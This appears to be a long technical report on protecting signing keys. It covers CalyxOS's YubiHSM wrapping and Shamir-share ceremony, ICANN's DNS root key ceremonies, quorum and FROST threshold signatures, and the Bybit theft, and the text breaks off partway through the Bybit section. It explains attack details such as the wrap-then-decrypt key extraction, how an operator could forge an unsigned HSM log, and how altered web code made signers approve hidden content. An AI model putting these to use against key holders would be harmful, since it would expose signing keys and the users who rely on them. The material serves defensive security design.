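CalyxOS uses a different key for each phone model and for various parts of the system. There are about 50 in all, and they don't all fit on a YubiHSM 2. Yubico says the device can hold 68 RSA keys of 4,096 bits each, but the certificates that go with the keys also take up space, which may explain why 50 don't fit. The same device can hold up to 255 elliptic-curve keys, far more than an evaluator is likely to need.

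The team's solution is key wrapping. A wrap key that stays in the HSM encrypts the signing keys, which the team can then store as ordinary files. To sign, the operator loads an encrypted key into the HSM, which decrypts it internally and uses it. The encryption method (AES-CCM, according to Yubico's *YubiHSM 2* backup guide) also detects changes, so the device rejects a damaged or altered file. An evaluator with only a few keys would still want wrapping for backups, because it could then copy its encrypted keys like any other files.

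Wrapping can introduce a well-known weakness in PKCS#11 devices. If a key has permission both to wrap other keys and to decrypt ordinary data, a program can ask the device to export a signing key encrypted with that key. The program can then submit the result for decryption as ordinary data, and the device will return the signing key unencrypted. The owner can prevent this by giving every key only the permissions it needs.

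The security of the encrypted files now depends entirely on the wrap key. If the HSM breaks and no other copy of the wrap key exists, every signing key is lost and users have to reinstall again. Keeping a copy in a file would bring back the original problem.

### Splitting the wrap key into shares

The team divided the wrap key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. They used Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, just as two points determine a straight line. The secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on that parabola.

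As an example with small numbers, suppose the secret is 5. The person who splits it picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17.

| Shareholder (x) | 5 + 3x + 2x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 49 | 15 |
| 5 | 70 | 2 |

Shareholders 3 and 4 have the same value but not the same share, because the number x is part of each share.

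To recover the secret, three shareholders multiply their values by fixed weights and add the results. The weight for shareholder i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two shareholders j. For shareholders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 15 = 39, and 39 leaves a remainder of 5.

Any other three shareholders get the same result. For shareholders 1, 4 and 5, the weights modulo 17 are 13, 4 and 1, and 13 × 10 + 4 × 15 + 1 × 2 = 192, which again leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17.

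Two shareholders learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. If shareholders 1 and 2 combine their values, they know that the secret is 24 plus the third share, modulo 17. The third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret is too. For a real wrap key, which is up to 256 bits long, the software uses the same method with far more possible values.

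The method doesn't detect a wrong share. If shareholder 3 misreads 15 as 14, the sum is 38 and the group recovers 4 without any warning. CalyxOS would notice the error when the HSM tried to decrypt a signing key and rejected it, but an evaluator should test this before it needs the backup.

Any three of the five shares can rebuild the wrap key, so the team can lose two and still recover, and two dishonest shareholders can't rebuild it. A share stays valid after its holder leaves, even if the team issues new shares of the same key. Three former shareholders who kept their shares and had the encrypted files could therefore recover every signing key. Re-encrypting the signing keys under a new wrap key protects the new files but not copies of the old ones. An organisation with high turnover should collect or destroy shares as people leave, and replace the signing keys once too many shares are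 unaccounted for.

CalyxOS's *Security FAQ* states that shared custody leaves no single person with "sole control". This is true of the backup, but everyday signing needs only one operator with one HSM and doesn't involve the shareholders.

### The key ceremony

A YubiHSM 2 can't split a wrap key itself. Yubico's setup program splits the key on the attached computer, where the whole key is briefly in memory. It then shows the shares on the screen, according to Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Setup Tool*. While the wrap key is in memory, malicious software on that computer could copy it, and the wrap key can decrypt every signing key. The computer maker Oxide also wrote its own program for this job, *offline keystore*. According to the program's notes, Yubico's splitting code relied on a software component that its author had abandoned.

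CalyxOS held its ceremony in early 2026, with most of the team in one room:

1. Beforehand, the team put its scripts and a copy of Tails, an operating system designed to leave no traces on the computer, into a single disc image and burned it onto a DVD. Other people can rebuild exactly the same image from public files.
2. Immediately before the ceremony, the team bought a laptop from a randomly chosen shop. It bought a USB stick at random too. An attacker could hardly have tampered with these particular items in advance.
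3. They kept the laptop offline from the first time they switched it on.
4. Using the Windows system that came with the laptop, the operator computed the SHA-256 hash of the whole DVD and read it aloud, and everyone compared it with the expected value.
5. They created a Tails USB stick from the DVD and restarted the laptop from it.
6. They reset two YubiHSM 2 devices to their factory settings, one for daily use and one as a spare, and switched on logging.
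7. A script created three login credentials, for a signing operator, an administrator and an auditor.
8. The script generated the wrap key with the HSM, split it into five shares and loaded it into both devices. It encrypted each share and each credential so that only the intended recipient could read it.

The team generated the signing keys afterwards, and by April it had signed its first component, a small photo app.

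The hash in step 4 protects against a swapped or altered DVD only if the computer reports it correctly, and here an unfamiliar copy of Windows calculated it. Buying the laptop at random makes a targeted attack very unlikely, but would not help against malicious software that the manufacturer had installed on every unit. Computing the hash on a second laptop of a different make would cost little and remove most of that risk.

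*Publicly auditable YubiHSM logs*, by the developer karalabe, describes a way to make the backup without the key ever entering a computer's memory. The second HSM creates its own key pair for wrapping and gives out only the public key. The first HSM encrypts the signing key with that public key, and only the second can decrypt the result. This method needs no shares and makes the ceremony much simpler, but the key is lost if both devices are lost. It suits an evaluator that can keep three or four HSMs in different places. CalyxOS has two, so it has good reason to want shares as well.

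Karalabe also recommends checking that the device is genuine. Each YubiHSM 2 contains a factory certificate that can be traced to Yubico, and the device can issue a statement that a given key originated inside it. An evaluator could publish this statement next to its public key to give relying parties some evidence that no key file ever existed.

### What the Trail of Bits audit found

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the ceremony scripts for one week in January 2026. Its report, *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026), lists one medium-severity finding and two informational ones.

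The medium finding was that the scripts did not check the factory reset well enough to rule out rogue administrator keys. A new YubiHSM 2 has an administrator login with the password "password", so anyone who handles the device before its owner can log in and add a second administrator. A factory reset removes such additions. A manual reset, according to Yubico's *Reset YubiHSM to Factory Settings*, requires pressing the metal rim while inserting the device and holding it for at least ten seconds. Someone who lets go too early may believe the reset worked and, during the ceremony, load real keys onto a device that still has the hidden administrator. A script can guard against this by listing everything on the device after the reset and stopping if it finds anything except the factory login.

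The informational findings were that the signing credential's password had less than 80 bits of randomness and that some keys had permissions they did not need. Neither would give an attacker access by itself. Guessing a password with 79 bits of randomness would take about 300 sextillion attempts on average, and unneeded permissions matter mainly in combinations such as the wrap-and-decrypt trick.

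This is a good result for a small team, but the review was short, and its title mentions only the ceremony scripts. CalyxOS's Security FAQ describes it more broadly, as an audit of its "provisioning + signing infrastructure". The team's daily signing routine and its changes to Android's signing programs deserve a separate review, since the team will use them far more often than it holds ceremonies.

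A team can also drop its precautions soon after a careful ceremony. CCAT, a telescope project with a data centre in Cologne, created its root key on 29 April 2026 with two Nitrokey HSM 2 devices, a two-person rule and witnesses, according to CCAT's *Lessons learned* from that day. When the project put an HSM into service five days later, one person did the work with only an AI assistant to check it. CCAT notes that the assistant got the system's architecture wrong twice before getting it right. The assistant may have been useful for finding errors, but CCAT lost the protection of a second person who has a separate password and can refuse to go on.

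### Operator, administrator and auditor

Each login credential on a YubiHSM 2 has a list of permitted commands. CalyxOS created three credentials. Roughly, the operator signs, the administrator changes keys and settings, and the auditor reads the log. Yubico's *Backup and Restore Key Material* describes a similar split, with one credential for the application that uses the keys and another for auditing. In its procedure, the owner also destroys the factory login.

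This division is useful only if different people hold the credentials. If one person has all three, an intruder who takes over that person's computer gets all three. In a small organisation, the auditor's credential is the best one to give to someone outside the technical team, because it allows no signing and the auditor's work takes little time.

The HSM's log has room for 62 entries. When it is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones, so a dishonest operator could sign a malicious file and then run 62 harmless commands to erase the evidence. The Force Audit setting prevents this by making the device refuse any command it can't log until somebody retrieves the old entries. According to Yubico's *Logging and Logs*, the owner can lock the setting so that only a factory reset, which would also destroy the keys, turns it off.

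Logging has to be on, and Yubico's documentation is inconsistent about whether it is on by default. *Logging and Logs* describes it as enabled by default for all operations, while *Set Command Audit Option* describes it as disabled. Karalabe's device logged only its own start-ups until karalabe changed the settings. An evaluator should sign something as a test and check that the operation appears in the log.

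A single Android build involves many signatures and would quickly fill the log's 62 entries. CalyxOS therefore wrote a program that intercepts each signing command and saves the log to disk. The team then sends the log to an append-only repository, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and an automated job there checks it.

### What the log leaves out

Karalabe published real log entries from a YubiHSM 2. One of them records a test signature:

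| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 | Position in the log |
| Command | 0x56 | Sign with ECDSA |
| Length | 34 | Bytes of input |
| Session key | 1 | Login credential used |
| Target key | 1 | Signing key used |
| Result | 0xd6 | Success |
| Tick | 12051 | Internal counter, not a time of day |
| Digest | 2acd83fb... | Hash of this entry and the previous digest |

The 34 bytes are a two-byte key number and a 32-byte SHA-256 hash, but the log does not include the hash. An honest credential and a forgery would produce entries that look the same, and neither entry would have a date. CalyxOS acknowledges that its team has to keep a copy of everything it signs to investigate an incident. The copies don't help much if the operator leaves out only the malicious file, since an extra entry is hard to spot among the many signatures of an Android build. But an evaluator signs only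 once per credential, so counting the entries would reveal an extra signature.

The log is also unsigned. Each digest is the first 16 bytes of a SHA-256 hash over the entry and the digest before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But the calculation uses no secret, so an operator who wants to hide entry 19 can delete it before the log reaches the repository, renumber the later entries and recompute their digests. The automated check would pass because the false chain is consistent.

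The HSM's own memory would still contain the true chain, so an auditor who connects to the device directly and reads the latest digest would see that it differs from the one in the repository. This works only if the auditor is connected to the right device, not a substitute. In November 2025, Torsten Grote of the CalyxOS team asked karalabe how to make an authenticated connection to the right HSM to make up for the missing signature.

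Karalabe had tried to solve a related problem: an owner could keep using the HSM but stop publishing its log, and outsiders couldn't tell the device from an idle one. Karalabe proposed regular proofs that the published log was up to date. At each deadline, the owner would take the hash of the latest Bitcoin block, which nobody can know in advance, and send the HSM a series of commands to delete nonexistent keys, with key numbers that encoded the hash. The commands would fail, but the log would record them. Karalabe later withdrew the scheme because it lacked any signature from the HSM, so an owner could have made up the whole log on a laptop. A workable version would have the HSM sign the latest digest together with the block hash, using a key reserved for that purpose.

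More expensive HSMs make their logs harder to forge. A Thales Luna computes an authentication code for every log entry with a secret unique to that device, according to Thales' *Audit Logging*, so an operator without the secret can't construct a false chain. Other Lunas in the same group can check the codes, but outsiders without one still depend on the owner. A log that outsiders can check for themselves has to be kept outside the HSM.

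Even a perfect log would record a malicious signature only after the device had made it. The CalyxOS team admits that its operator can sign anything, including a fake app that would replace the real one on a user's phone. When the team presented the system in early 2026, it had not yet explored requiring two HSMs for one signature.

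## The DNS root key and signing that needs several people

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a short file that lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .org or .jp. The DNSSEC extensions let each level of the system sign its data so that resolvers, the programs that look up names for users, can detect forged answers. Two keys protect the root zone. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, signs the file every day with a working key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, holds the root key and uses it to sign only the list of public keys that resolvers should accept for the root zone. Resolvers store the public half of the root key and trace other DNSSEC signatures back to it.

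ICANN needs the root key only about four times a year, so it can require several people to take part in every use. Its IANA team has held these signing sessions, called key ceremonies, since June 2010, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. An evaluation body that issues thousands of results a day could copy this arrangement by having a quorum sign the list of working keys, then using those keys to sign credentials without the quorum. Someone who steals a working key could still forge credentials, but the quorum can remove that key from the list without asking relying parties to install a new root key.

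### Two sites and two safes

ICANN keeps the root key in HSMs at two sites, El Segundo in California and Culpeper in Virginia. Each site has a ceremony room that leads to a caged safe room. One safe there holds the HSMs. The other holds deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access as follows:

| Role | What the person holds | Number of people |
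|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | A guard key, needed to open any deposit box | At least 2 per site |
| Equipment safe controller | Combination of the safe with the HSMs | 2 per site |
| Credentials safe controller | Combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | 2 per site |
| Crypto officer | Key to one deposit box, which contains that officer's cards | 7 per site |
| Internal witness | No key, but the administrator can't enter the ceremony room alone | At least 2 per site |
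| System administrator | Codes for programming the doors and alarms | At least 2 per site |
| Recovery key share holder | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | 7 in total |

Routine signing takes at least nine people: an administrator, two internal witnesses, one controller for each safe, three crypto officers and a system administrator. Nobody may control both safes or serve as a crypto officer at both sites. The crypto officers and share holders are "trusted community representatives", people from the technical community who work for neither ICANN nor Verisign and have no contractual obligation to attend.

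IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every smart card to 11223344 and publishes it, so only possession of the cards matters. But the cards stay in locked boxes at ICANN's facility, and the crypto officers take home only the keys to the boxes. This protects the root key well against an outsider or a single dishonest employee. It is weaker against ICANN itself, which could hire a locksmith to drill the boxes. Staff who did so would have to break numbered seals and hide the damage from cameras, auditors and the officers at the next ceremony, so against ICANN the quorum mostly helps others notice misuse. The recovery share holders are a stronger check because they keep their shares themselves, in bank boxes or similar places.

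### The ceremony of August 2026

One or two months before each ceremony, Verisign generates a key signing request, a file with the public keys for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. On 12 August 2026, the participants in ceremony 62 met in El Segundo to sign the keys for the last quarter of the year. IANA's procedure for such a ceremony goes like this:

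1. Before the day, IANA staff compute the SHA-256 hash of the request and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
2. The administrator and an internal witness enter together, and the others follow under escort. The controllers open the safes, and each crypto officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator.
3. Three officers' cards go into the HSM, one at a time. The three officers must stay for as long as the HSM is active.
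4. The administrator loads the request from portable media. The signing software checks that Verisign holds the matching private key and that the request follows from the previous one. If the software can't trace it to the previous request, a Verisign representative whom the participants know confirms the hash.
5. The HSM signs nine lists of public keys, one for each ten-day slot of the quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap.
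6. Staff export the signatures, deactivate the HSM, and seal the equipment and cards in tamper-evident bags before returning them to the safes.

Participants in Ceremony 62 also had to prepare for a new root key, due to take over on 11 October. In IANA's standard schedule, the old key signs the first ten-day slot of the quarter and the new key signs the later slots, starting on the eleventh day. The switch therefore needed no separate ceremony, and in October Verisign only had to publish signatures that already existed.

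IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists four signing logs: one for the planned change, one for extending the existing phase and two for backing out. The operators could therefore have postponed or reversed the change without an emergency meeting. An evaluator that replaces its own top-level key could prepare a similar fallback. It would have to guard the unused version carefully, because relying parties' software would accept that version too.

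IANA broadcast the ceremony live. It then published the annotated script, the signing logs, an HSM log, the signing computer's operating system with its hash, and footage from three audit cameras. Anyone can compare the script with the footage and could notice an unexplained command or a bag with the wrong serial number, though they can't see inside the HSM. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a participant, describes the community members as witnesses. With several of them in the room, ICANN would find it hard to depart from the script unnoticed.

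### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before ceremony 40, workers at El Segundo were replacing the locks on both safes when one old lock failed and its safe would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) stated the next day that the material inside was not at risk.

The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith drilled for 20 hours while IANA staff took turns guarding the site, and called it the first delay in ten years. In APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a community representative writes that drilling is the manufacturer's remedy for such a failure. Three representatives were able to stay, so the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February. With only two, IANA would have had to reconvene later or change the next ceremony in Culpeper. It would have had time for either, because the signatures then in use were valid until the end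 of March.

Two months later the equipment worked but the people couldn't travel. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options in order of preference:

- Hold the April ceremony in Culpeper as planned.
- Hold it with representatives who lived in the United States. Only three of Culpeper's seven did, so one illness would have stopped it.
- Hold it in El Segundo with a minimum of local people and without the required representatives in the room.
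- Stop signing the root and ask resolver operators worldwide to switch off DNSSEC checks.

Without new signatures, DNSSEC checks would have begun to fail in July. ICANN chose to hold the ceremony in El Segundo. According to ICANN's *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), it worked with four representatives to send their credentials to four surrogates in the Los Angeles area. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the surrogates were ICANN staff and that only seven people were on site. The representatives took part remotely.

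When IANA first raised the idea, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present "will shatter confidence" in the model. The objection had merit, because although the HSM still received three sets of cards, people with a single employer supplied them, so the quorum was not independent that day. The choice was still better than asking the whole internet to turn off its checks, and ICANN limited the damage by signing nine months of key lists at once. The next ceremony, in February 2021, covered another nine months, and the following one was in October 2021.

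Signing ahead carries a risk because somebody has to store valid signatures for months. IANA's current policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In an emergency, it allows later expiry dates if Verisign consents and the executives of both organisations approve. IANA then withholds the extra signatures until they are within 180 days of expiring. An evaluator could adopt the same rule for its list of working keys. It could also choose its spare key holders so that one travel ban wouldn't stop all of them from travelling.

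### A new root key on new hardware

On 13 April 2023 IANA announced that the manufacturer of its Keyper Plus HSM was leaving the business. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that the device could not export a key to another maker's product. CalyxOS kept its keys transferable to avoid this situation. ICANN's key was better protected against copying, but ICANN could not switch to another maker's HSM without changing the root key.

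Two weeks after the announcement, IANA generated a new root key, KSK-2023, on the old hardware to keep its options open. It later abandoned that key without using it. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) selected the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, partly for its built-in display. In April 2024 IANA introduced the new devices at Culpeper and generated KSK-2024.

The replacement is certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a lower level than the Keyper's FIPS 140-2 Level 4. ICANN argues that the main loss is active tamper detection, which needs constant power and so makes a battery a single point of failure. It adds that if intruders got physical access to the HSMs, ICANN would respond the same way at either level. This argument is reasonable for devices that spend most of the year in a guarded safe, but it would be weaker for an HSM in a shared server room.

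The key change went to plan. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* confirms that KSK-2024 has signed the root's key list since 11 October 2026. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change was complete but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. A month earlier, Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) had warned that AI-written code with its own DNS configuration might miss the change. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and can go back to it until then.

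Resolvers had 21 months to adopt the new key. It appeared in the root zone in January 2025, in a list signed by the old key, and resolvers that update automatically were due to trust it after observing it for 30 days. An evaluator needs a similar way to eventually replace the key built into relying parties' software. That software can fetch working keys from a list, but it needs the built-in key to check the list.

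### Separation of duties

Verisign chooses the working keys and prepares the request, but can't sign it with the root key. IANA runs the ceremony without holding Verisign's working key. The community representatives bring the means to activate the HSM and watch the ceremony. An outside firm audits the records, and for the 2023 period this was the accounting firm RSM US LLP (ICANN, 2024). In an equivalent arrangement for an evaluation body, one team would run the tests and write the credential, another would operate the signing system, people from outside both teams would act as key holders, and an auditor would report to the oversight body.

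NIST gives the relevant rules in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, and in the FIPS 140 standards. Three ideas are easy to confuse:

| Idea | NIST's wording | What it means for the root key |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties (control AC-5) | "Define system access authorizations to support separation of duties" | Verisign prepares the request and IANA operates the HSM |
| Dual authorisation (control AC-3(2)) | "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute" | The HSM needs three crypto officers' cards |
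| Split knowledge (FIPS 140-2) | "split into multiple key components, individually sharing no knowledge of the original key" | Seven people hold shares of the backup key |

Under AC-5, an organisation also identifies and documents the duties it wants to separate. In its discussion of AC-5, NIST says that people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. For dual authorisation, the organisation lists the commands or actions that need it, and NIST suggests rotating the authorisers to reduce the risk of collusion.

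Split knowledge protects a secret while people carry it, and dual authorisation controls who may approve its use afterwards, but neither provides the other. An evaluator could give five directors shares of a backup key and still let one engineer sign alone every day, as CalyxOS does. When a supplier promises "multi-person control", the evaluator should ask about both.

A weak point in ICANN's arrangement is that the committee that approves its rules, the Policy Management Authority, is internal to ICANN. The committee changed the procedures on 6 April 2020, and staff then used the representatives' credentials on 23 April without breaking any written rule. ICANN handled this openly, with a board resolution and public consultation. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, a run that includes 2020. But an auditor tests whether an organisation followed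 its rules, which the organisation may have just rewritten. An evaluator should let its oversight body veto changes to the quorum, because otherwise the operator could lower the number of signers before an inconvenient decision.

### Four ways to require several people

An HSM quorum protects the DNS root key day to day, and secret sharing protects its backups. Multi-signatures and threshold signatures are the other main ways to require several people for signing.

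| | Key rebuilt from shares | HSM with a quorum | Multi-signature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the whole key exists | In one machine during use | In the HSM | Each signer has a separate key | Nowhere, if the signers create it jointly |
| What enforces the quorum | Arithmetic, until the key is whole | The HSM's firmware | Relying parties' software | Arithmetic |
| What a relying party checks | One ordinary signature | One ordinary signature | Several signatures | One ordinary signature |
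| Where to see who took part | A separate record | The HSM's log or the ceremony record | The signatures themselves | A separate record |

Rebuilding a key from shares suits backups but not regular signing. The computer that combines the shares holds the whole key each time, and anyone who copied it then could sign without the quorum from then on.

An HSM with a quorum avoids this because the key never leaves the device. The issuer has to trust the manufacturer to enforce the quorum rule correctly, and the holders have to check what the HSM will sign once they activate it. At ICANN the three officers must stay in the room throughout. If they left after inserting their cards, the operator could use the active HSM alone.

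Multi-signatures need the least special equipment. Five directors could each have an inexpensive HSM from a different maker, and a credential would carry three of their signatures. Anyone can see who approved it, and the issuer can replace one director's key without touching the others. But the relying party's software has to reject any credential that lacks valid signatures from three different authorised keys. Software that stops after the first valid signature would turn a 3-of-5 rule into 1-of-5. Microsoft's mail software failed in a similar way when it checked the signature but not the key's authority.

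Threshold signatures are useful where an issuer can't change the relying parties' software. The output is one signature under one public key, and existing programs can check it if they support the signature scheme. However, the signing process is more complicated. The signature also doesn't show which holders took part, so an issuer that wants to hold them accountable must have each one sign a separate approval record.

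### FROST in two rounds

FROST is a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519 scheme. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg proposed it in 2020, and the Internet Research Task Force published a specification, RFC 9591, in June 2024.

FROST, like ordinary elliptic-curve signing, uses a secret key d and a public key Q = dG. Each holder i has a share dᵢ, which is a point on a polynomial curve like the one CalyxOS used to split its wrap key. The same type of weights, wᵢ, would combine any m shares into d, but nobody does that calculation. A coordinator, who needs no share, passes messages between the chosen signers.

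In **round one**, each signer picks two fresh secret numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and sends the points Aᵢ = aᵢG and Bᵢ = bᵢG to the coordinator. The signers can do this before anyone knows what they will sign.

**Round two.** The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of points. Each signer checks the message and then does the following:

1. It hashes the public key, the message, the list and each signer's number to get a binding factor tᵢ for each signer.
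2. It adds up Aᵢ + tᵢBᵢ over all the signers to get a point R.
3. It hashes R, Q and the message to get a number c, the challenge.
4. It computes zᵢ = aᵢ + tᵢbᵢ + c·wᵢ·dᵢ, sends zᵢ to the coordinator and erases aᵢ and bᵢ.

The coordinator adds the answers to get z and publishes (R, z) as the signature. A relying party checks that zG = R + cQ. The equation holds because the weighted shares add up to d, although no one ever held d.

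The small shares from the CalyxOS example illustrate the arithmetic, which is all modulo 17. Holders 1, 2 and 3 have shares 10, 2 and 15 with weights 3, −3 and 1, and the secret is 5. Suppose the challenge is 7.

| Signer | Random part (aᵢ + tᵢbᵢ) | 7 × weight × share | Answer modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 210 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | −42 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 105 | 9 |

The answers add up to 20, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17. One person with the whole key and the random number 4 + 9 + 6 = 19 would have computed 19 + 7 × 5 = 54, which leaves the same remainder. The random parts hide the shares from the coordinator.

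The second random number prevents a known attack. In simpler designs with only one, a dishonest signer could open many signing sessions at once, choose its own points after seeing the others', and combine the honest signers' answers into a signature on a message they never approved. The binding factor ties each answer to one message and one list of points, so answers from different sessions don't combine this way.

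A signer that uses the same random numbers twice can expose its key share, so restoring a signing machine from an old backup is dangerous. If a chosen signer drops out in round two, the others have to start again. The coordinator can identify a signer who sends a wrong answer by checking each zᵢ against that signer's public share. RFC 9591 describes key creation by a trusted dealer, who knows the whole key at the start, but it doesn't cover joint key creation. An issuer that wants a key nobody has ever held also needs a joint method from another document.

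FROST doesn't produce ECDSA signatures, which AgentDID uses. The ECDSA formula divides by a secret random number k, and signers who each know only part of k need a more complicated protocol to do that. Ordinary Ed25519 software can verify signatures from FROST's Ed25519 version. The standard PKCS#11 commands don't cover FROST shares, so an issuer may have to keep the shares on ordinary computers. Whether three such computers with different administrators are safer than one good HSM depends on how well the administrators look after them.

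NIST is studying multi-party threshold schemes through a call for submissions. It published a first draft of the call in January 2023 and a revised draft in March 2025. Teams are invited to submit schemes, with specifications and working code, for NIST's existing signature types and for other cryptographic tasks. NIST wants the submissions as reference material for later recommendations and is not approving FROST or any other scheme through the call. An evaluator with government customers should ask them whether they would accept a threshold product before building one.

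### Choosing the quorum

A larger quorum makes forgery harder and routine signing easier to interrupt. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised over some period and a 10% chance of being absent on a given day, and that these events are independent. With 3 of 5, an attacker needs at least three compromised holders:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116, or about 0.12%.

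Signing is possible if no more than two holders are absent:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 10 × 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.991, or about 99.1%.

The same calculation for other quorums gives:

| Quorum | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that signing is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
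| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 99.98% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 97.4% |

The percentages for each holder are guesses, but the pattern is still useful. ICANN requires 3 of 7 holders for routine signing, which favours availability. That makes sense because a missed deadline would break DNSSEC. It requires 5 of 7 for the backup key, which favours secrecy, since it should rarely need the backup and could wait a few days for a fifth person. A small evaluator with five suitable people would do well with 3 of 5.

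Copying credentials raises the risk that they fall into the wrong hands. If each of five holders keeps a spare card in a different place, and each card has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of a holder's two cards is compromised is 9.75%. The chance that this happens to at least three of the five holders rises from 0.12% to 0.80%. ICANN accepted some of this risk with the new HSMs. The old cards worked at only one site, but the plan for the Thales devices made the credentials at both sites identical, and ICANN relies on the deposit boxes to keep the two sets apart.

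### Holders who fail together

All these figures assume independence, and key holders often have the same employer. Suppose that, besides the 5% risk for each person, every employer has a 2% chance of a breach that compromises all its holders at once. An intruder might take over the system that manages staff laptops, for example, or a manager might put pressure on the whole team. For a 3-of-5 quorum the risk becomes:

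| Where the five holders work | Chance that an attacker can sign |
|---|---|
| All at one employer | 2.1% |
| Three at one employer, two at others | 2.2% |
| Two, two and one | 0.80% |
| Five different employers | 0.30% |

Adding two outsiders to three insiders doesn't help in this example, because a breach of the insiders' employer still compromises the three holders needed to sign. The issuer should limit any employer to two of the five holders. This also stops one employer from blocking signatures, which takes three absent holders. Absences can be linked too. A 5% chance of an event that keeps everyone away lowers the availability of a 3-of-5 scheme from 99.1% to 94.2%.

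Shared software has a similar effect. If the holders at five different employers all use the same signing program, one false screen could deceive them all, and a 1% chance that somebody has tampered with the program raises the risk from 0.30% to about 1.3%. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* makes the related point that seven cardholders who rely on one mistaken script don't provide seven independent judgments. At least one holder should compute the credential's hash with a different program on a different type of computer.

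Otherwise separate organisations can share a risk by using the same hardware. Verisign used the same Keyper model as ICANN, so the manufacturer's exit affected both of the root's keys. Wessels (2025) announced in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* that Verisign would start signing with a Thales HSM on 1 July 2025. Both keys now depend on Thales, so a serious flaw in its products could affect both at once.

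## The Bybit theft, AI agents and approval of the wrong content

Quorum approval relies on members knowing what they are approving. On 21 February 2025, three authorised signers at Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. Their signatures gave thieves control of about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft, the largest in the industry's history, to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

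Bybit already had two of the protections that an evaluation body might buy first. It had kept the ether (the currency of the Ethereum network) that was later stolen in a multi-signature wallet, a blockchain program that released funds only with valid signatures from three of six signers (Curvegrid, 2025). The signers used hardware devices made by Ledger. Bybit used a free web application from the company Safe to propose transfers and collect signatures.

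Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was at home in Singapore when he and two other executives approved the transfer. The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the finance chief phoned him half an hour later to say that all the ether was gone.

### How the attackers changed the transfer

The attack began at Safe. On 4 February, one of its developers downloaded a project that posed as a stock-market simulator and infected the developer's laptop, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The developer was one of very few people with high-level access to Safe's systems. Safe's Amazon cloud account required a new multi-factor login every 12 hours, and the attackers tried and failed to register their own login device, as CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach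 led to Bybit hack* reports. So they took over sessions the developer had already opened and worked during the developer's usual hours.

At 15:29 UTC on 19 February, the attackers replaced a code file that Safe's website sent to visitors' browsers. The new code stayed inactive until Bybit's next transfer from the wallet, almost 47 hours later, according to the forensic findings that The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes. It acted on only two wallet addresses, Bybit's and another that probably belonged to the attackers, who may have used it for testing.

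Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, work through the altered file. When a Bybit signer clicked to sign, it did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer meant to approve.
2. It put different content in its place and sent that to the signer's hardware device.
3. Once the device had signed, it put the original transfer back beside the new signature and sent both to Safe's server.

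The next signer therefore saw the expected transfer waiting for approval, and the same thing happened again.

| Field | Intended transfer | Content the devices signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A contract written by the attackers |
| Amount of ether | The sum to move | 0 |
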